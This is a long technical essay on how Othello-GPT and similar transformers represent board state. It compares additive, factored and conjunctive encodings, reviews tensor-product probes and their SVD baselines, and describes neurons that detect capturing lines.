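In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in how models learn new tasks. They took models that already predicted Othello moves, assigned a random label of 0 or 1 to every board, and trained the models further on a small number of labelled games. A model that bases what it learns on the board should give the same answer for two games that end in the same board, and often different answers for games that end in different boards.

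The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on treating identical boards alike, about the same as a transformer with no Othello training. It scored 0.62 on telling different boards apart, worse than the untrained one's 0.84. All the models that Vafa and colleagues tested were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board instead, many of its incorrect boards still had the correct legal moves. They conclude that such models often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

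These results suggest that a model might rely more on features such as "this line allows a capture" than on the contents of squares. But Vafa and colleagues measured what models learn from new labels, which can differ from what the models' activations contain. Probes read single squares from Othello-GPT with 99% accuracy, and editing its representation of a single square changes its predictions as expected. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and conclude that all of them learned the board layout. The models' board features also closely resembled one another.

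A likely reason for a model to track squares without being asked to is that it can use each one many times. D4 shares a row, column or diagonal with 24 of the squares where a player can move, so its content can affect whether each of those 24 moves is legal. Working out the owner of D4 once is simpler than doing so separately for every pattern that includes it.

### Too many combinations

The main argument against combined encodings is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of squares. A line of eight squares has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible patterns. A joint encoding of that line needs 6,560 dimensions, while a factored encoding needs 16. The whole board has more than $10^{30}$ combinations.

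There are also too many combinations for a model to learn each one from examples. Once a game is well under way, the board is almost certain to be new to the model, so an encoding with a separate entry for every board would be useless at that point. Othello-GPT still predicts legal moves on new boards, and even on edited boards that no game can reach, so it must be able to combine parts it has learned separately.

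However, the parts need not be single squares. The 20 million training games contain over a billion positions, so the average pattern of a given row appears more than 100,000 times, which is plenty of data for the model to learn many of these patterns as wholes. The model also doesn't need all 6,561 patterns of every line, since the rules of capture involve only 960 patterns on the entire board. The combinatorial explosion rules out joint encodings of whole boards and means that complete joint encodings of long lines would take up a lot of the model's capacity. But it is a weak argument against a limited set of useful features that each encode a combination of squares.

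Conjunctive features can still make it harder to learn a probe for a single square. Take again the model that stores $A$, $B$ and $AB$, with the four boards at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Suppose we train a probe for $A$ on three of the boards and leave out the one on which both discs are mine. The missing board is equally far from the other three, and $A$ is yours on two of them. A maximum-margin classifier therefore wrongly classifies $A$ as yours on the missing board. If the model didn't store the product $AB$, the same method would classify the missing board correctly.

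*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of several two-valued concepts. In one version of the theorem, each training set contains a starting combination and, for each concept, one further combination that differs from it only in that concept. If the classifiers from every such set are correct on all combinations and assign the same probabilities, the encoding must be a sum of one vector per concept, with perpendicular directions for different concepts.

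This strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions, and Uselis and colleagues call one of them, the requirement of identical probabilities, an idealization. They tested image models rather than sequence models and found only partial agreement with the predicted structure, though models with more of that structure did better on new combinations. The theorem also concerns classifiers that read out the concepts themselves, whereas Othello-GPT's output depends on combinations of squares.

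### Five hidden processes

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn joint or factored encodings. They trained small transformers on symbols from artificial processes with hidden states. At each step, such a process emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer who knows these probabilities can keep a *belief*, which in the simplest case is a list with the probability of each hidden state, and update it after every symbol. If $\eta$ is the belief, written as a row of numbers, and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

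$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of the symbol $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

If the process consists of $N$ parts, these are *conditionally independent* when every such matrix is a tensor product:

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \dots \otimes T_N^{(x)}$$

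The probability of any joint change of state is then a product of one factor for each part. The parts may still influence each other through the symbols they emit, but once the observer has seen the symbol, it can update its belief about each part without using its beliefs about the others.

A belief is a *product state* if the probability of every combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Suppose that there are two parts with two states each, and that their first states have probabilities $p$ and $q$. The product state is

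$$\big(pq,\; p(1-q),\; (1-p)q,\; (1-p)(1-q)\big)$$

Shai and colleagues proved that updates with conditionally independent parts turn product states into product states, and that the linear map from the joint encoding to the factored one loses no information about such states. In the example, the map yields $p$ and $q$, which determine all four numbers.

A belief that is not a product state loses information when it is converted to factored form. If the observer is sure that both parts are in the same state but thinks either state is equally likely, the belief is $(\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12)$. Its factored form is $p = q = \tfrac12$, the same as for two independent parts that are each equally likely to be in either state.

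In the main experiment, five processes ran side by side. Three had three hidden states each and emitted one of three symbols. The other two came from a more general class, related to quantum systems, and emitted one of four. Shai and colleagues turned each combination of five symbols into a single token, which gave $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens. They numbered the tokens arbitrarily, so nothing in a token indicated that it had parts. The belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so a factored encoding needs 10 dimensions and a joint one needs 242, as in the earlier calculation for five parts.

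The transformer had four layers and 120-dimensional activations. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas a joint encoding would have needed 135. Since 120 dimensions cannot hold a full joint encoding, Shai and colleagues also trained models with up to 480 dimensions, and these factored the processes too.

They then checked whether the processes had separate subspaces. They varied the symbols of one process, kept the other four fixed, and subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, which left only the variation due to the chosen process. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and the pooled data had 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. These counts don't show whether the subspaces were perpendicular, because two directions at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. To test that directly, they averaged the squared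 cosines of the angles between two subspaces, which gives 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Using the two main directions of each process, they found that this average fell markedly during training for all ten pairs.

The separation begins before the first layer. The table that assigns each token its initial vector had only about 12 important dimensions, which is the number needed to encode the five symbols separately, with two dimensions for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol alphabet. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues linked the processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the symbols of the processes before it. The processes remained conditionally independent, and the model again used 10 dimensions.

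They also tested a case where factoring makes predictions less accurate. With probability $\varepsilon$, they replaced a token with a random one. If one part of a token looks implausible, the whole token is probably noise, so the observer should also distrust its other parts. The beliefs about the five processes therefore become correlated, and a factored encoding predicts worse than a joint one.

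At every reported noise level, up to 50%, the model's activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded only later, and by more when there was more noise. With noise of 5% or less, they stayed close to the factored form throughout. Even at the highest noise levels, the final activations resembled a factored encoding more than a joint one. Shai and colleagues see this as evidence that transformers are inherently biased toward factored encodings, because the models learned one first even where it made their predictions worse. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, also came closer to a factored encoding, though less clearly.

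It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models, because most of the training sequences were only eight tokens long and the researchers built the data from five parts of equal size. Weak conjunctive features could also lie in the 5% of variance that the dimension counts exclude. In these data, the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the prediction of its next symbol, so the experiments cannot show whether a model tracks more of the state than the next prediction requires, the question at issue in the Othello experiments of Vafa and colleagues.

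*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic data, in which a hidden variable with eight states influences ordinary-looking text. A linear readout recovered a somewhat noisy version of the correct belief from the model's residual stream. But with only one hidden variable there is nothing to factor, so the result does not distinguish between the two encodings.

### Fractured representations

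Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training tends to produce tangled parts rather than clean, separate ones. Their main example is a small network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so researchers can display every neuron's behaviour as a picture. The network came from Picbreeder, a website whose users bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train a second network to draw the same skull.

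The two networks draw practically identical skulls but represent them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing certain single weights opens the mouth or closes an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing single weights distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it splits one concept into pieces for different contexts, and *entangled*, because it mixes concepts that should be independent.

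In a fractured board representation, no single feature would represent "D4 is mine". The model might have one feature for this when C4 is empty, a second when C4 is mine and a third when C4 is yours. These are conjunctive features, so an accurate probe for D4 would again be no evidence against them.

Kumar and colleagues believe language models have the same problem. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave a wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese with the same numbers, which suggests it did not have one general procedure for adding. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its representation may have become unified, or that it may still be fractured in ways that more training data has hidden.

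They also cite a rule that other researchers found in Othello-GPT. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is far more specific than the rules of the game, and its condition is a conjunction, but its output is the content of three separate squares. Othello-GPT can therefore compute the board in a fractured way and still encode the result additively.

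The skull is also a poor guide to how models handle new combinations. The network was trained to reproduce one fixed image, and every pixel was in the training data, so a representation that worked for other skulls would not have helped. Kumar and colleagues think training on many skulls could lead to a unified representation. Shai and colleagues, whose models had to predict continually new sequences, refer to this debate and call their results a "reason for representational optimism".

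### What this implies for board games

The squares of an Othello board are correlated. For example, the discs that a move flips in one line all change to the same colour. The definitions of Shai and colleagues suggest that a factored encoding of the board need not lose information despite these correlations, although it did with the noisy tokens. Shai and colleagues do not apply their definitions to board games, and the argument from here on is not theirs.

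What matters for their theorem is whether squares are correlated in the belief about the current game. Correlations across many games are irrelevant. After a given list of Othello moves, only one board is possible, so the correct belief assigns it a probability of 1 and every other board a probability of 0. Such a belief is called a point mass, and it is always a product state:

$$P(s_1, \dots, s_{64}) = \prod_{i=1}^{64} P(s_i)$$

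For the actual board, all 64 factors on the right are 1. Any other board differs on at least one square, so at least one factor is 0. A factored encoding of a fully known board therefore loses no information, even if the squares are strongly correlated across games.

Storing an Othello board does not require a joint encoding, even though the squares are not conditionally independent. Whether a move flips D4 depends on other squares, so the matrix for a move is not a tensor product. This dependence makes the board harder to compute, but every legal move leads from one known board to another, so the belief remains a point mass.

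Uncertainty can make a combined encoding necessary. The rules of Othello leave no uncertainty about the board, but a transformer may not have finished working out the flips in its middle layers. Suppose I have just played A4, there are opposing discs on B4 and C4, and the model has not yet determined who owns D4, the last disc in the row. If D4 is mine, both discs flip, and otherwise neither does. With even odds, the probabilities that both discs flip, only B4 flips, only C4 flips, or neither flips are $(\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12)$. Separate probabilities for the two squares would allow one disc to flip without the other, which cannot happen. The model could avoid this with a joint encoding of the squares or, more simply, with a single feature for whether this line flips.

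Such uncertainty can last in games with hidden cards or in stories that leave facts open. In *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026), a Bayesian agent that ignored the resulting correlations lost the distinction between two hidden variables over a series of observations, as did a recurrent network with only its input and output connections trained. An agent that tracked the joint belief kept the variables separate, as did a fully trained network. A system may therefore need to track how the parts are related in order to form correct beliefs about each one.

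The output can also require combinations, even when the board is fully known. This did not happen in the main experiment of Shai and colleagues. When the parts are conditionally independent and the belief is a product state, the probability of the next token is a product of one number per part, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_n \log\big(\eta_n\, T_n^{(x)} \mathbf{1}_n\big)$$

A transformer's next-token scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so the model can calculate each score by adding contributions from separate parts of the world state, without needing a feature that combines them.

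The legality of an Othello move is not a sum of this kind. Othello-GPT calculates its scores with a linear readout, multiplying its last activation, after a rescaling step, by a fixed matrix. But no linear readout of an additive encoding can separate legal from illegal moves in general, as the example with two alternative pairs of squares showed. The last activation must therefore contain features that depend on several squares at once. Sixty such features would be enough, one for the legality of a move on each playable square, so nothing close to a joint encoding is needed. These features would fit easily alongside an additive encoding of the board, and adding them need not lower the scores of probes for single squares.

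## Shared structure among the square probes in Othello

An additive encoding gives every square its own vectors, but the vectors for different squares may be related. If D4 and G7 both change from "yours" to "mine", a model could represent both changes with one colour vector that it reuses for every square. Per-square probes share no weights, so they do not reveal such reuse.

### Roles and fillers

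Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed a format with this kind of reuse so that a neural network could store which value belongs to which variable. Adding up one vector for each item does not store this, because the sum of the vectors for "D4", "E4", "mine" and "yours" is the same whichever of the two discs is mine.

A *tensor product representation* divides a structure into *roles*, the places to fill, and *fillers*, the things that fill them. On an Othello board the squares are the roles, and mine, yours and empty are the fillers. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$ and each content $c$ has a vector $f_c$. To *bind* a content to a square, we take the outer product of the two vectors, which is a grid of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. The grids for all the squares add up to one matrix:

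$$B = \sum_s r_s\, f_{y(s)}^\top$$

Here $y(s)$ is the content of square $s$. Suppose the board has only two squares, with $r_{D4} = (1, 0)$ and $r_{E4} = (1, 1)$. Let mine be $(1, 1)$, yours $(1, -1)$ and empty $(-1, 0)$, so that the first number separates occupied from empty and the second separates mine from yours. If D4 is mine and E4 is empty, then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

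Recovering a filler from $B$ is called *unbinding*. We multiply $B$ by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the role we want and 0 with every other role. For D4 that vector is $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the second row of $B$ from the first and gives $(1, 1)$, the filler for "mine". For E4 it is $(0, 1)$, which picks out the second row, $(-1, 0)$, the filler for "empty". Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

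A shortcut is to multiply by the role vector itself, but this works perfectly only if the role vectors are perpendicular. Otherwise the fillers of other squares leak into the result, and the leak from role $j$ into role $i$ has a relative weight of $r_j \cdot r_i / |r_i|^2$. In the example, multiplying by $r_{E4}$ gives $(-1, 1)$, which is twice the vector for empty plus the vector for mine. Empty still has the highest dot product with this result, so we would read E4 correctly.

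Flattened into a vector, $B$ is an additive encoding. Its vector for a given content on a given square is the tensor product of two smaller vectors, and no part of it depends on two squares at once. The word "binding" can mislead here. As Smolensky explains in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, each number in the matrix detects a conjunction of a feature of the role and a feature of the filler, such as "near the left edge" and "mine". Finding a tensor product in Othello-GPT would therefore tell us how the single-square effects relate to each other, but it would not be evidence of conjunctive features across squares.

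### A probe with shared parts

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe of this form on Othello-GPT. The probe learns a linear map $M$ from the 512 numbers of an activation $h$ to a small matrix, along with one vector for each square and one for each content. Its score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

$$B = M(h), \qquad \ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

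The factored probe then applies a softmax, as the ordinary probes do. With 52 numbers per square vector and two per content vector, it was 99% accurate at the seventh layer, the same as the ordinary probes. One number per content vector was too few. In the trained probe, the main axis of the three content vectors separates empty from occupied, and the second axis separates mine from yours, as in the example above.

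Lee and colleagues also tried splitting each square into a row and a column. This version has eight row vectors $u_i$ and eight column vectors $v_j$, maps the activation to a three-dimensional array $\mathbf{T}$, and scores a square by

$$\ell_{ij,c} = \langle \mathbf{T},\; u_i \otimes v_j \otimes f_c \rangle$$

It was also nearly perfect with eight numbers in each row and column vector.

All these probes are linear functions of the activation. If we multiply out the factored score, it becomes an ordinary dot product:

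$$\ell_{s,c} = \tilde w_{s,c} \cdot h, \qquad \tilde w_{s,c} = M^\top \text{vec}(r_s f_c^\top)$$

where vec writes a matrix out as a list. A factored probe is thus a set of 192 linear directions, one for each square and content, which have to be built from shared parts. It cannot find anything that ordinary linear probes miss. What it can show is that 192 separately learned directions are more than the job requires.

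### How much the sharing saves

The factored probe has 56,582 parameters, 41,722 fewer than the ordinary probes' 98,304. Most of this saving comes from removing a redundancy in the ordinary probes. Adding the same amount to all three scores of a square leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two directions per square can produce the same probabilities as three. Rewriting the ordinary probes this way loses nothing and brings them down to $64 \times 2 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ parameters, a saving of 32,768. Only the remaining 8,954 come from sharing parts.

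The table compares the probes. The third column gives the maximum number of activation dimensions that can affect the probe's answers. The probe in the second row is the rewritten version of the one in the first, and the last two rows show the comparison with truncated SVD discussed below.

| Probe | Parameters | Dimensions read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, three directions per square | 98,304 | 128 | 99% |
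| Ordinary, two directions per square | 65,536 | 128 | 99% |
| Row-and-column (8 × 8 × 2) | 65,670 | 128 | 99% |
| Factored (52 × 2) | 56,582 | 104 | 99% |
| Ordinary, cut to rank 80 | 56,320 | 80 | 85% |
| Ordinary, cut to rank 120 | 84,480 | 120 | 99% |

The row-and-column probe saves nothing beyond the rewriting. With eight numbers per row vector and eight per column vector, each square can have two dimensions of the array to itself, so the probe can reproduce any set of 64 ordinary probes. Lee and colleagues found that it learned roughly this arrangement, since its row vectors were almost perpendicular to each other, as were its column vectors. The same holds for the factored probe with 64 numbers per square vector. When they multiplied out its parts, the resulting directions were nearly identical to those of ordinary probes trained independently, for every square and content.

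When each square vector has fewer than 64 numbers, the squares cannot all have their own dimensions. With 56 numbers, the directions still matched the ordinary ones closely, though no longer perfectly. With 52, the probe reads the whole board from 104 dimensions instead of 128.

This result is probably not surprising, because a simple calculation suggests that going from 64 dimensions to 52 is a mild reduction. Suppose 64 squares each hold $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and a linear probe reads them all from 52 dimensions that treat every square alike. The readout for a square then contains $52/64 \approx 0.81$ of its true value, plus interference from the other squares with a standard deviation of about 0.39. The sign comes out right about 98% of the time, even though the squares are independent. The calculation is only a rough guide, since squares on a real board have three possible contents and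 are correlated with each other.

In one baseline, Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones. They drew a random vector for each of the 192 combinations of square and content, and made each board's activation by adding up the 64 vectors that apply to it. These vectors share no parts, yet a factored probe trained on the artificial activations also reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that Othello-GPT's encoding has shared parts.

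### Is truncated SVD a fair comparison?

Lee and colleagues tested whether the factored probe only reflects low rank in the matrix of ordinary probe directions, meaning that all 192 directions lie close to a space of fewer dimensions. They approximated this matrix using *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. Keeping the $k$ largest gives the closest possible matrix of rank $k$. At rank 80, which takes about as many parameters as the factored probe, accuracy fell to 85%. It returned to 99% at rank 120, which takes 50% more parameters than the factored probe. They conclude that the factored probe has learned more than a low-rank version of the ordinary probes.

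The comparison favours the factored probe because the two probes are matched on parameters, but the factored one can use 104 dimensions and the truncated one only 80. The factored probe can use more because its square and content vectors take up 3,334 parameters, whereas a rank-104 probe without shared parts needs 19,968 for the same purpose. Needing fewer parameters is an advantage of the factored form, but part of the gap between 85% and 99% probably comes from the extra dimensions.

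SVD also optimizes the wrong thing, because it keeps the truncated weights as close as possible to the originals regardless of how often the probe's answers change. This problem is well known in neural network compression. *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) traces it to an objective that ignores how much each parameter matters to the task, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) points out that truncation can discard small weights that matter because their inputs are highly active. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), truncating the learned weight changes to rank 64 preserved 88% of their squared size, but accuracy stayed near chance in most of the conditions tested.

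A stronger baseline would be a low-rank probe trained for accuracy from the start. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such probes by factoring the weight matrix into two thin matrices, $A = LR$, and training both. When labeling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, a rank-10 probe got 97.0% right, compared with 97.2% for a probe with no rank restriction. Sixty-four squares that can vary separately won't compress nearly as well as one label per word, but a trained rank-80 probe on Othello-GPT should still do better than a truncated one.

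Lee and colleagues don't report a probe of this kind in the main text or the appendices. The factored probe itself has rank 104, so we already know that a rank-104 probe can match its accuracy. If a trained probe also reached 99% at rank 80, the claim that the factored probe has found structure beyond low rank would lose most of its support.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found similar redundancy in models trained on text. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, they used small tensor networks to compress whole collections of linear maps that decode facts, with little loss of accuracy.

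### Editing one square and several

Lee and colleagues also used the factored probe to edit the board. To change square $s$ from one content to another, they replaced one outer product in $B$ with another and translated the difference back into an activation:

$$\Delta B = r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top, \qquad z = M^{+}\,\text{vec}(\Delta B), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \frac{z}{|z|}$$

Here $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which gives the smallest change in the activation that produces $\Delta B$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They applied the edit at every layer, at the last position in the sequence. In each of 1,000 test positions, they flipped or removed a disc, using only target boards whose legal moves differed from the original's. They counted a move as predicted if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

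The errors fell almost to zero with the factored, row-and-column and ordinary probes alike. This confirms that the factored directions affect the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that they work better than the ordinary ones, which they closely resemble. For each test position, Lee and colleagues tried edit strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 in steps of 0.25. When editing several squares, they tried every combination of strengths, or 1,000 for three squares. Some of the success may come from this tuning.

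The edits to several squares are more informative about combined encodings. When Lee and colleagues added together the changes for the individual squares, the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the new board. If Othello-GPT relied heavily on stored features for pairs of squares, this method would leave those features out of date, and we would expect errors. But the model may recompute such features from the edited squares in the next layer, so the result is evidence mainly against pair features that persist from layer to layer.

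### Board-like geometry

The strongest evidence that the structure comes from Othello-GPT is the arrangement of the 52-dimensional square vectors. For each square with k neighbours on the board, counting diagonals, Lee and colleagues took the k most similar square vectors. About 60% of these belonged to true neighbours, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Most of the others belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

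They also calculated the cosine similarity for all 2,016 pairs of squares and asked how well the distance between two squares predicts it. They grouped the pairs by the number of rows and columns between them and used each group's average as the prediction. For Othello-GPT this explained 54% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.54$). Two baselines show how much of that could arise without the model:

| Factored probe trained on | $R^2$ |
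|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random vectors for each square and content, real boards | 0.24 |
| Boards with randomly coloured squares | 0.03 |

The 0.03 is what we should expect if the similarities had nothing to do with the board, because fitting 63 group averages to 2,016 pairs explains about 3% of the variance by chance. The 0.24 must come from the boards. Neighbouring squares tend to have related contents, so a probe that has to let some square vectors overlap probably does the least harm by overlapping those of neighbours. The statistics of the boards do not account for the substantial difference between 0.24 and 0.54.

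However, these similarities are not fixed by what the probe computes. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$(G r_s)^\top (G^{-\top} B)\, f_c = r_s^\top B f_c$$

so we can stretch or skew all the square vectors, adjust $M$ to compensate, and get the same scores with different cosines. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the factorization is not unique. The geometry depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions training happens to reach, and the comparison with baselines is meaningful only insofar as training treats all three cases alike. It also depends on the squeeze, since the row and column vectors were almost perpendicular when they had room to be.

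Other work gives some independent support. In 2022, Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their per-square probes and joined neighbouring squares with lines, and the result resembled the board's grid. A network with random weights produced a jumbled version of the same grid, so some of the pattern appears without training. Lee and colleagues did not use an untrained network as a baseline. Yuan and Søgaard compared the embeddings of squares in other Othello models, and in the two examples they describe, the square most similar to the model's top move was next to it.

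### Reading a board and building one

Lee and colleagues claim only that the directions of the ordinary probes can be factored in terms of squares and colours. They do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours, and they leave open how the factors relate to the model's mechanisms.

This caution is justified because the probe is trained only to classify the contents of squares correctly. $M(h)$ therefore need not equal a sum of outer products, even though the probe's form is based on that sum. Like the ordinary probes, a factored probe with enough dimensions cannot distinguish an additive encoding from a joint one.

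We can test how a model stores the board by trying to reconstruct its activations from roles and fillers. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, did this with recurrent networks that encoded a sequence of digits as one vector and then reproduced the sequence from it. They fitted a tensor product to the vectors, fed the approximation to the second half of the network, and checked whether it still produced the right digits. For a network that read from left to right, it did so over 99% of the time when a digit's role was its position counted from both ends, 87% when positions were counted from the left, and 11% when they were counted from the right. We can therefore use this method to reject a wrong description of the roles, which we often can't do using a linear probe's accuracy.

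Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show how the two directions are related. They fitted tensor products to networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The approximations explained 94% of the variance in the activations on average, and the networks gave the right output from them 99.97% of the time. A single fit also supplied linear probes for all six positions, which mostly matched probes trained separately for each position. In an exploratory experiment, the approximation generalized to filler-role pairs left out of the training data. A similar test on Othello-GPT could hold out every board on which D4 is yours and check whether the vectors learned from other squares predict the activations for those boards.

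One could use the same approach to look for combined encodings directly, because roles need not be fixed positions. Smolensky also describes roles defined by their neighbours, such as "comes right after $x$ and right before $y$", which an earlier model of English past tenses had used for sounds in a word. On an Othello board, such a role might be "D4, with C4 yours and E4 empty", and binding the content of D4 to it would produce a conjunctive feature of three squares. McCoy and colleagues included neighbour-based roles among the six schemes they compared, but only roles based on tree positions fitted a network built to process digits in a tree structure. Lee and colleagues used only the squares themselves, or their rows and columns, as roles, so they did not test whether Othello-GPT also has features for a square together with its neighbours.

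## Neurons that detect patterns across several squares

Lee and colleagues studied how Othello-GPT stores single squares. Patterns of several squares are easier to look for in the MLP neurons, because a neuron can stay off until several conditions hold together. Each MLP layer also has 2,048 neurons, enough for each of the 960 lines that allow a capture to have its own, while the residual stream has only 512 dimensions.

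### How a neuron recognizes a line

In the shortest capturing line, an empty square is followed immediately by one opposing disc and then one of the player's own discs. Nanda found a neuron for one such line, which runs diagonally from C0 through D1 to E2 (Nanda uses letters for rows and numbers columns from 0). The neuron is called L5N1393, meaning neuron 1393 in layer 5. Layer numbers also start at 0, so layer 5 is the sixth of eight.

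An idealized version of this neuron is simple. Let $e = 1$ if C0 is empty, $y = 1$ if D1 is yours and $m = 1$ if E2 is mine, and let each be 0 otherwise. If the encoding of the board is additive, a weighted sum of the activation can produce $e + y + m$. The neuron then subtracts a threshold:

$$n = \text{ReLU}(e + y + m - 2)$$

The three squares have 27 possible combinations of contents. The sum is 3 for one of them, 2 for six, and 1 or 0 for the other 20. Only the complete line exceeds the threshold, so $n$ is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other 26.

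Real readouts are noisy, and a slightly higher threshold makes the neuron more robust. With $2\,\text{ReLU}(e + y + m - 2.5)$, the output for a complete line is still 1, but each of the three readouts can be off by up to 1/6 without making the neuron respond to an incomplete line.

One neuron can also cover lines of different lengths. Let $y' = 1$ if E2 is yours and $m' = 1$ if F3, the next square on the diagonal, is mine. Then

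$$\text{ReLU}(4e + 4y + 2m + y' + m' - 9)$$

is positive if the player can capture D1 alone or D1 and E2 together, and zero otherwise. The large weights on $e$ and $y$ make those two conditions compulsory, and the small ones leave a choice between the two endings.

This implements the AND in the rule for legal moves. The neurons for different lines can implement the OR by all raising the score of the same move. If $k$ lines allow a capture and each adds 1, the score is $k$. Every legal move should get the same probability, so a score above 1 is too high. A neuron in a later layer can remove the excess, since $k - \text{ReLU}(k - 1)$ is 1 for any positive $k$.

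L5N1393 resembles the idealized neuron but is messier. Nanda compared its input weights with the probe directions for single squares and found the expected pattern of C0 empty, D1 yours and E2 mine. The probe directions accounted for 64% of the input weights. Among positions from 50 games, those that activated the neuron most always had D1 yours and E2 mine. However, the neuron stayed off in many positions that contained the line, so it probably depends on something else too. It also slightly raises the score for D1, which makes little sense because D1 is occupied whenever the line is present.

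Wong (2025) found a similar neuron in a model trained on a 6-by-6 board. It activates strongly when F2 is empty, F3 is yours and F4 is mine, and it raises the score for F2.

### Othello-GPT as a set of local rules

These neurons are common in Othello-GPT. Lin and colleagues (2024) described the model as a large collection of independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. They treated each neuron as a classifier for the lines that make a particular move legal, and found 610 neurons that detected one such line, or a group of them, with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) build on this study in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

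The neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all capturing lines. With a looser cutoff of 0.9 and no restriction on layers or moves, the share rose to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 lines, but 76 of these start from the four centre squares, where nobody can play. If their percentages are shares of 1,036, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the other 960 lines.

When Lin and colleagues switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by 1.5% on average, while the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. Switching them off in the last layer instead raised the matching move's probability by 15% on average. They suspect that these last-layer neurons hold scores down because training rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. The neurons could do this by subtracting the excess from the scores of moves that are legal along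 several lines.

Other rules help compute the board state itself. Kumar and colleagues cite one that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's after a move to A4 if B4 and C4 are occupied. Neuron L1N421 carries out this rule. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* is the research note that documents the rule and traces how the neuron works. One neuron in layer 0 responds to a move on A4 and activates L1N421. Another layer-0 neuron responds when B4 is empty and suppresses L1N421 more strongly than the first activates it. Three attention heads supply the information about B4 from earlier moves.

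The rule ignores the colour of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong. In 50 test games, L1N421 stayed off in exactly the six where B4 or C4 was empty when a player moved to A4. In seven other games, at least one of the two squares belonged to the player about to move, but the neuron fired anyway and shifted the record in the wrong direction. The model reached the right answer later, usually in layer 3 or 4. Other neurons also contribute. In the position that led to L1N421's discovery, it accounted for about 37% of the model's layer 1 shift in C4, and two similar neurons accounted for another 30%.

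Lin and colleagues found that the rule does not carry over to shifted positions on the board. Othello-GPT has to check all lines in the same pass, so it would need separate neurons for separate places even if they all followed the same capture rule. Separate neurons are therefore consistent with a single rule, but the absence of a shifted copy suggests that training found different shortcuts for different parts of the board. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the model also contains a more compact algorithm.

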